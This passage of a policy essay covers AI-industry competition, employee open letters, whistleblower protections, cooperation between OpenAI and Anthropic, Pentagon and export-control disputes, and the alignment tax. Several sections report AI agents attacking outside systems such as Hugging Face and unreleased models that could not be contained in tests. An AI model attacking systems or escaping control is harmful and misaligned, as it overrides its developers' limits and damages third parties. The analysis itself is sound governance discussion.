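For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Their average estimate for a catastrophe from competitive dynamics was 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). It fell to 7% when they assumed that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. This was one of the largest falls for any risk. The experts may think competition is easier to deal with than most dangers, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a high estimate also has more room to fall.

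Another of the 24 risks was "governance failure", which meant laws and regulators failing to keep pace with AI. None of the 24 dealt specifically with how a company makes its decisions. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14% to 17% for the chance of catastrophe from governance failure and competitive dynamics. The 17% is for competitive dynamics, so the figure for governance failure was probably about 14%.

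The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were told to consider who ought to act, who had the skills and resources, and who contributed to the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI typically got a 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public typically got a 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues worry that developers and governments could fail together, because competition gives developers a reason to press for weaker rules.

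Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and just 68 said they knew about competitive dynamics. When all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most popular choices. People who study competition may understand its dangers better than others, or they may have chosen to study it because it worried them. The survey is also weak evidence of what AI companies' staff think, since only 9 of the 227 experts who described their employer worked at a frontier AI company.

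### Easy agreement and harder questions

In an earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that companies should follow each practice. Seven practices had 98% support, including tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before release and outside audits of models.

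Developers have since adopted some of these practices, at least in part. Tests for dangerous capabilities became the core of their safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic now let outside evaluators work on their premises, with limits on what they may see or publish. Some AI companies already followed some of the listed practices in 2023, which may be one reason their respondents agreed with the list more strongly than academics did.

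The experts gave the least support to practices that involved rival companies. About 42% agreed that companies should notify other labs, the only practice without majority support, while 29% were neutral, 16% didn't know and 13% disagreed. Having labs scrutinise one another was also among the least popular ideas.

Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should follow particular practices, but not what they should give up to do so. A manager could sincerely support outside audits and still oppose one that would delay a launch by two months. To learn about such choices, we need accounts from people who have watched managers make them.

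### Anonymous accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told the news site Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

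Some employees feared that their executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Fuller test results might change the minds of executives who underestimate a danger, but not of those who put profits first. The fear about profits is a prediction, so it is weaker evidence than an account of a decision executives have already made.

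An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither reply shows whether executives understand the danger as well as their researchers do.

Some people in the two companies have suggested keeping the strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports this. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

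Readers can't question Mills's sources or check what each was in a position to know. Some of those who described the debate about training new models did not work at either company. "Many employees" could also mean fifty people or five thousand.

Some staff have expressed similar worries under their own names. Mills reports that Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, who was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure". Hours later, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warning that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that some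 important colleagues who stayed at the company agreed publicly that the race could end in catastrophe.

The worry about speed therefore doesn't depend on anonymous sources. The complaints about executives rely more on anonymous sources, although former OpenAI managers and directors made similar complaints under oath about earlier years.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They also wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development,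 not that anyone slow down yet.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the software developer Simon Willison gave a count of 1,324 a few days later. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the first day's list, shows that 867 people gave their names, which anyone can look up, and 267, just under a quarter, signed anonymously. The list gives the anonymous signatories' employers, but outsiders have to take the organisers' word that these people work there.

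Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) reproduces a rough count of signers as a share of each company's staff, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares do not measure how many employees agreed with the letter, because some may never have seen it and others may have agreed but preferred not to sign. Mowshowitz points out that senior researchers signed at a higher rate than other staff. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

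Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which made the request harder for governments to dismiss but the signatures weaker evidence of dissent. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, and some may have signed partly for that reason. Even so, hundreds of signatories withheld their names. They may have feared their managers or wanted to avoid abuse from strangers online. Some may have signed before they knew their employer would approve.

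The signers wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed while opposing a halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signers he had talked to didn't want a pause.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, complained that the wording hid such differences. For example, a reader might take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies, while a signer might mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but defends it because it allowed more people to sign. The ambiguity also means that readers can learn less from each signature about what the signer believes.

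The letter is good evidence that many insiders, including some who run the companies, see the race as a collective action problem. This supports the models in which developers would rather all hold back than all race. But the signatories also blame competition, which is convenient for the executives among them, who could sign without promising to change anything at their own companies. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing, so the letter doesn't refute Karnofsky's argument that one or two unwilling companies could spoil an agreement.

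### A public statement against Anthropic

Outsiders organised a harsher statement in November. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that serve its interests, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

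The signers disagree about much else. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, points to the signer Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants faster AI development. Soares and the leaders of groups that campaign for a pause also signed. Other signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate in economics Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Some signers have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

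None of the listed signers names Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as a current employer, though one is a former OpenAI researcher. Most of them therefore had to judge Anthropic from public evidence, which readers can check. Anthropic did withdraw its promise to pause. The claim that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is only partly fair, because the company put an earlier exception in a footnote but announced the 2026 revision openly, and Karnofsky defended the revision at length.

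The signers object that Anthropic alone presents itself as an AI safety company while taking part in the same race as its competitors. Their statement does not claim that Anthropic is less safe than those competitors. A reader could accept the criticism and still think, as the scorecards suggest, that Anthropic takes more precautions than most.

### Why staff stay silent

Employees usually own shares in their company, which gives them a reason not to harm it. A fall in the share price matters less to them than the risk of losing their job. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million in shares and will receive another $1 million by staying for two more years. If a public warning lowers the share price by 1%, the engineer loses about $30,000. If the company dismisses the engineer for giving the warning, the engineer loses the $1 million and a salary. An engineer who has already sold enough shares to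 live on can afford to resign and speak.

Contracts can keep employees quiet even after they leave. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise. But the threat could work even if the company never carried it out, and the public could not tell how many people had stayed quiet because of it.

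The next month, current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to accept four principles, which AI for Less Suffering, a website, summarises:

- Companies don't use agreements to stop people from criticising them over risks.
- Employees can report concerns through a process that is verifiably anonymous.
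- Employees may raise risks with regulators and the public.
- Companies don't retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee might misjudge a risk or reveal something that helps a competitor or a criminal. But without it, a company can ignore an internal report and then punish the employee who takes it further.

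Companies were slow to publish their whistleblowing policies. When campaigners launched *Call on AI companies*, five of the six developers they targeted had not published one. OpenAI had, but its reporting channels ran through its legal team, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. An employee might reasonably hesitate to confide in lawyers who would have to defend the company if the complaint led to a dispute. Anthropic had still not published its policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but it had done so by the following summer.

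LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a general California statute protects workers who report violations of the law, either to the government or inside their company. It does not cover workers who report a serious danger that breaks no law. This is a large gap in AI, where few laws set safety standards for models.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company if they reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Developers can't use contracts to prevent such reports, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for them.

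SB 53 does not protect employees who take the same concern to a reporter, which gives people like Mills's sources a good reason to stay anonymous. Its protection for reporting a catastrophic danger also leaves out most engineers, because managing such risks isn't their job. An engineer outside the safety team who notices that a monitor has been switched off may have to persuade a colleague on that team to report it.

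Legal protection may also do little for someone who fears looking foolish or difficult. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports on interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers readily recognised ethical risks, but many lacked the authority, incentives and support to act on them. These findings cover AI work in general, so silence may be more or less common at frontier developers.

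### How many employees share these concerns

A single honest insider can reveal that a model escaped or that a manager cut a test short, but finding out how many employees distrust their executives takes a representative sample. Suppose 30% of a company's staff distrust the executives and are ten times as likely as their colleagues to talk to a reporter. About 81% of the reporter's sources will then be distrustful. If only 10% of the staff are distrustful, they will still make up about 53% of the sources. Fear has the opposite effect, because the most worried employees may also have the most to lose by talking.

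There seems to be no public survey of a representative sample of frontier developers' staff. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, but did not focus on those at frontier developers. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns to protect AI employees who speak up, has invited staff at six large developers to take an anonymous survey about what stops them from raising concerns. Participation is voluntary, so the survey has the same selection problem as a staff letter.

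AIWI also has to keep out impostors without identifying anyone. It asks questions that only an insider should be able to answer and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. On its website, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee might notice the contradiction and decide not to answer.

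Researchers could avoid much of this problem by drawing a random sample from a company's staff list, if the company agreed to share it. With 200 honest answers, their estimate would usually be within about seven percentage points of the true figure. To protect people who fear being identified, they could ask each employee to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if tails. Nobody could then tell from a "yes" what a particular employee thinks. If 65% say yes, about 50 of those percentage points come from the employees who tossed heads and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the staff hold the view. This method needs about four times as many answers for the same precision.

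## Attempts at coordination between companies and governments

The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown. Rival companies have cooperated on a few narrower matters since 2025. The US government has restrained AI developers, but it has also pressed one to drop a restraint. How long such arrangements last depends largely on what each side could gain by breaking them and how soon the others would notice.

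### Safety tests and a shared secret

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models for problems that the developer's own tests might have missed. They published their findings on 27 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI examined two Claude models, and Anthropic examined four of OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. The finding about o3 is believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor.

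Each company could have exaggerated the other's faults to win customers. But because the models were already on sale, anyone could repeat a test that looked unfair, and neither company risked having to delay a launch. Having rivals scrutinise each other was among the least popular ideas in Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey. The exercise shows that rivals can do this, but not that either company would hold back a model because the other had found a fault in it.

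The two companies cooperated on something more serious in 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both are restricting access to the research. They also plan to move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) recorded that the two companies and six others, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call for everyone to switch quickly.

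Either company could have won scientific fame by publishing the weaknesses first. But both rely on the internet's security, so a careless disclosure would have hurt them too, and the other side would have noticed it within hours. The government also had an incentive to keep the weaknesses secret, because intelligence agencies could use them to spy. Outsiders cannot check whether anyone is quietly exploiting the weaknesses in the meantime.

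Keeping the weaknesses secret gives only limited time, because a third company could find them separately, as these two did. According to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The companies also agreed on what to publish and how to protect their systems, which is much easier than agreeing to develop their models more slowly. In August, they had joined more than 100 other companies in urging organisations to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). That appeal also didn't require any company to give up a lead.

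### Why a joint pause might be illegal

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that US competition law might forbid developers from agreeing to do this.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. A standard example is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause by AI companies is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

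Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. Its rivals may simply carry on.
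- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. However, one company's failed test still stops another company's product.
- If the companies formally agree with one another to pause, a court may treat this as an illegal limit on output.

A pause would be more likely to hold if the companies notified one another, verified compliance and punished cheats, but these steps would also help a prosecutor prove that an illegal agreement existed.

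Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused, so customers who proved that a pause had cost them $2 billion could recover $6 billion. State attorneys general could also sue even if the federal government chose not to.

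A company that doesn't want to pause could also use this legal uncertainty as an excuse. Clearer official guidance would help reveal which companies are really worried about the law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require a pause when a model crosses a set threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could be used to hide ordinary collusion.

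### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can punish an AI company for the restraints it adopts, as well as impose restraints on every company. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept the new terms, and Amodei refused on the 26th. In early March, the Pentagon declared Claude a "supply chain risk" and ordered staff to remove it from its systems within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's opinion.

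Also on 24 February, Anthropic published the safety framework without its promise to pause. Within two days, the company gave up one unilateral commitment and kept another despite the obvious harm to its business. One likely reason is that refusing the Pentagon endangered one group of customers, while a pause of several years could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier. The dispute did not stop it from selling shares to the public in November. Its leaders may also have cared more about these two limits, or been surer of what the limits would achieve.

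In court, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might add new restrictions later. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that did not trust Claude could stop buying it (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Swingle's worry is reasonable for a military that builds its systems around a supplier's model. But the label also stops other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so it does more than let the Pentagon choose a different supplier.

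Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Temporarily blocks the label | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the label while the case continues |
| 27 August | Rules the label unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one |

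Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

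The majority on the Washington court thought it was reasonable to fear that Anthropic would stop Claude from doing national security work. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to do so. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work, despite Anthropic's victory in California. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

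### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In the days before the Pentagon applied the label, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to join Anthropic in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half of the signers anonymous. The total later approached 1,000.

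The signers thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in. They wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. An invented example shows when they would be right. Suppose accepting the Pentagon's terms is worth 3 to a company. Refusing is worth 5 if its three rivals also refuse, because the Pentagon then has to accept the limits, but nothing if any of them gives in. The company should refuse only if it thinks all three are more than 60% likely to do the same. If it thinks each rival is 80% likely to refuse, independently of the others, the chance that all three will is about 51%, so it should accept. If the letter raises its estimate for each rival to 90%, that chance becomes about 73% and the company should refuse.

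More information does not help if one company is willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Engadget reported that xAI had already agreed to do classified work that week. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But after the Pentagon applied the label, TechRadar wrote that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Even if a company kept its limits, its staff would struggle to verify this, because most employees, like the public, cannot read a classified contract.

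Before March, a developer that refused might have expected to lose a contract. Because of the label, the next one might also lose business with other military suppliers. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument to the court, warning that American companies risked punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

### The executive order and the export controls

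A June 2026 US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order included a statement that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. The government had punished Anthropic three months earlier for restricting its models. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

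OpenAI could not take full advantage of Anthropic's absence. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split the model into restricted tiers, because officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic. A state can solve part of the collective action problem this way. A company that voluntarily lets officials examine its model for a month may give a rival a month's lead, but that lead is much smaller if officials also delay the rival's model.

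But the companies had few published rules to follow. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge whether the models were safer on 1 July than on 12 June. Unpredictable restrictions can also discourage honest testing, because a developer that expects officials to withdraw a model over a worrying result has a reason to look less hard for one. Anthropic's staff similarly had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

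By the autumn the government preferred to let the companies supervise themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside checks and board supervision. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). A signatory could therefore cut its safety spending without facing a legal penalty, which may help explain why even xAI signed.

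Basu also describes a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to attack outside systems. If the report is right, structural secrecy doesn't explain why OpenAI was unprepared in July, because the warnings had reached people with the power to act. Self-policing would then rely on the judgement of executives who had already dismissed such warnings.

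### Talks between the United States and China

Some American officials reject a slowdown because they think China would not join it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is high enmity, at which a team will accept a great deal of risk to avoid losing.

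After a summit later that month, the United States announced that the two governments had nevertheless agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the channel, which he described as a hotline, and cited a White House fact sheet. The fact sheet gives one government's account of the agreement and, unlike a treaty, does not bind either country.

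Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

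An unwritten promise about military decisions is very hard to check because neither country is likely to let the other inspect its command systems. Each could also gain a faster weapon by breaking the promise. The word "involved" is ambiguous too, since it could mean that a person approves every strike or only that a person switched the system on. The Pentagon may prefer the looser meaning, because earlier in the year it refused to let Anthropic's contract rule out fully autonomous weapons.

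The hotline has better prospects because both countries can gain by using it. If AI agents from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese bank, a quick explanation could stop China from treating it as an attack by the US government. But the US government could explain the break-in only if it knew about it. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a call a week late might not prevent retaliation. For the hotline to be of much use, companies would need to detect escapes faster and tell their governments immediately.

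### Proposals to slow the whole industry

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps, each requiring cooperation among more parties than the last. First, each company admits outside evaluators who can verify that it keeps its promises, as Anthropic has begun to do. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

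His November essay outlines a US law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The law would let the government block risky training and require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

This waiting period would slow development most when AI was advancing fastest. Suppose a developer needs four months to build a much stronger model. A three-month wait makes the cycle seven months long and cuts the number of new models from three a year to fewer than two. If AI later shortens the building time to one month, the same wait cuts the number from twelve a year to three. These figures assume that all work on the next model stops during the wait, but staff could keep working with older models, so the real delay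 would be shorter. Outsiders also can't see how a company uses a model internally, which makes the rule hard to enforce without evaluators inside the company.

OpenAI's leaders have also called for limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reports. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documentation before training continues. This addresses the danger more directly than a fixed wait, but it would be harder to enforce because someone has to judge whether the documentation is good enough. An evaluator can check a fixed wait using only the dates and a record of how the company used the model. A developer that judges its own documentation has the same incentive to approve its own work as it has with capability thresholds.

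Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. American politicians may find this attractive, but China has a reason to refuse, since agreeing would mean staying behind.

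David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*. The term means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. Amodei had already acknowledged that critics made this accusation whenever Anthropic advocated regulation. He answered in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it was already taking first steps to follow his proposed rules voluntarily.

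Some people who want strict rules share Sacks's suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks it foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. They object to who writes the rules, which would not justify relying on the accord. Sacks praised the accord as companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start".

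Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on which companies it burdens most. If audits cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, but half of revenue for one earning $100 million. Congress could avoid this disparity by applying the rule only to the most capable models. A waiting period could hurt the leader most, because a rival with a weaker model might be free to catch up while the leader waited. Lobbying records offer another test of the companies' sincerity. According to Axios, the New York politician Alex Bores has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

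### When coordination has worked

Amodei argues that companies can also improve one another's behaviour without a law or an agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI took on inside evaluators after Anthropic did, which fits this account. But OpenAI was also under pressure because of the attack on Hugging Face, and it gave some of its evaluators much less access than Anthropic gave METR. Competition for staff may encourage a company to adopt a popular practice in name but leave out its most demanding parts.

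Voluntary cooperation between rival companies has worked best when it required little sacrifice. Neither the 2025 tests nor the statement on cryptography required a company to let a competitor overtake it. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked companies to risk valuable contracts, but Google and OpenAI apparently negotiated for them anyway. In June 2026, two rival companies held back models at about the same time, but the government compelled them to, and in Anthropic's case the restriction lasted only a few weeks.

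The successful attempts may have worked partly because the danger was easy to verify, and not only because the companies had to give up little. Anthropic and OpenAI could each check the weaknesses in cryptography mathematically, so they did not need to argue about whether the danger was real. Companies rarely have such clear evidence that a future model will be dangerous. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case in which rivals agreed about a danger but had to give up a lot to avoid it, such as two developers finding the same dangerous ability in models they were both about to release.

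## How company decisions and alignment research depend on each other

Suppose two rival developers find the same dangerous ability in models they are about to release, and a researcher elsewhere knows how to train a model not to use that ability. Several people still have to act before this knowledge prevents any harm. Each developer has to hear of the method and believe it works. One has to accept the extra burden of using it, called the alignment tax. The other then has to accept it too, or somebody has to stop that developer from releasing its model without the method.

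### The chance of a method and the chance of its use

Let a be the chance that somebody finds an adequate method in time. Let d be the chance that, once the method exists, the leading developer uses it and its rivals either use it too or cannot go ahead without it. The chance of reaching safety this way is a × d.

Suppose alignment research has a 50% chance of finding a method that works (a = 0.5). Suppose also that the leading developer has an 80% chance of learning of the method and paying to use it, and that there is then a 50% chance that its rivals follow or a government stops them. The chance that every developer that isn't stopped uses the method (d) is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance of safety is a × d = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

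| Change | a | d | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Research improves | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Use improves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both improve | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Raising d by 0.1 helps slightly more than raising a by 0.1 because d is lower. If a were 0.2 and d were 0.8, raising a by 0.1 would add 0.08, while raising d by the same amount would add only 0.02. Nobody has measured either number, and one may be much harder to raise than the other. The formula also leaves out another way to stay safe, which is for developers not to build the dangerous model.

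### What alignment costs a developer

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on alignment, used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*. The entry *alignment tax* on the forum LessWrong describes two extremes. If an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, a developer has no reason to leave it unaligned. If alignment destroys all of the system's performance, the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. The tax probably lies between these extremes, and Christiano saw two ways to deal with it: developers can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it.

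A smaller alignment tax can change what a developer does even if its goals stay the same. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rival. It would lose its lead if it used a safety method that delayed its model by five months, but not if the delay were two months. Even a company that thinks the danger is imaginary might adopt a method that makes its product more reliable without adding expense or delay.

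Researchers often measure only part of the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score after, so a model that falls from 80 to 77 has a tax of 3 points. This definition leaves out staff time, launch delays and running costs, such as those of OpenAI's new monitoring. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of adding a method to a developer's existing training process, and predicts that developers will prefer methods that are easy to add.

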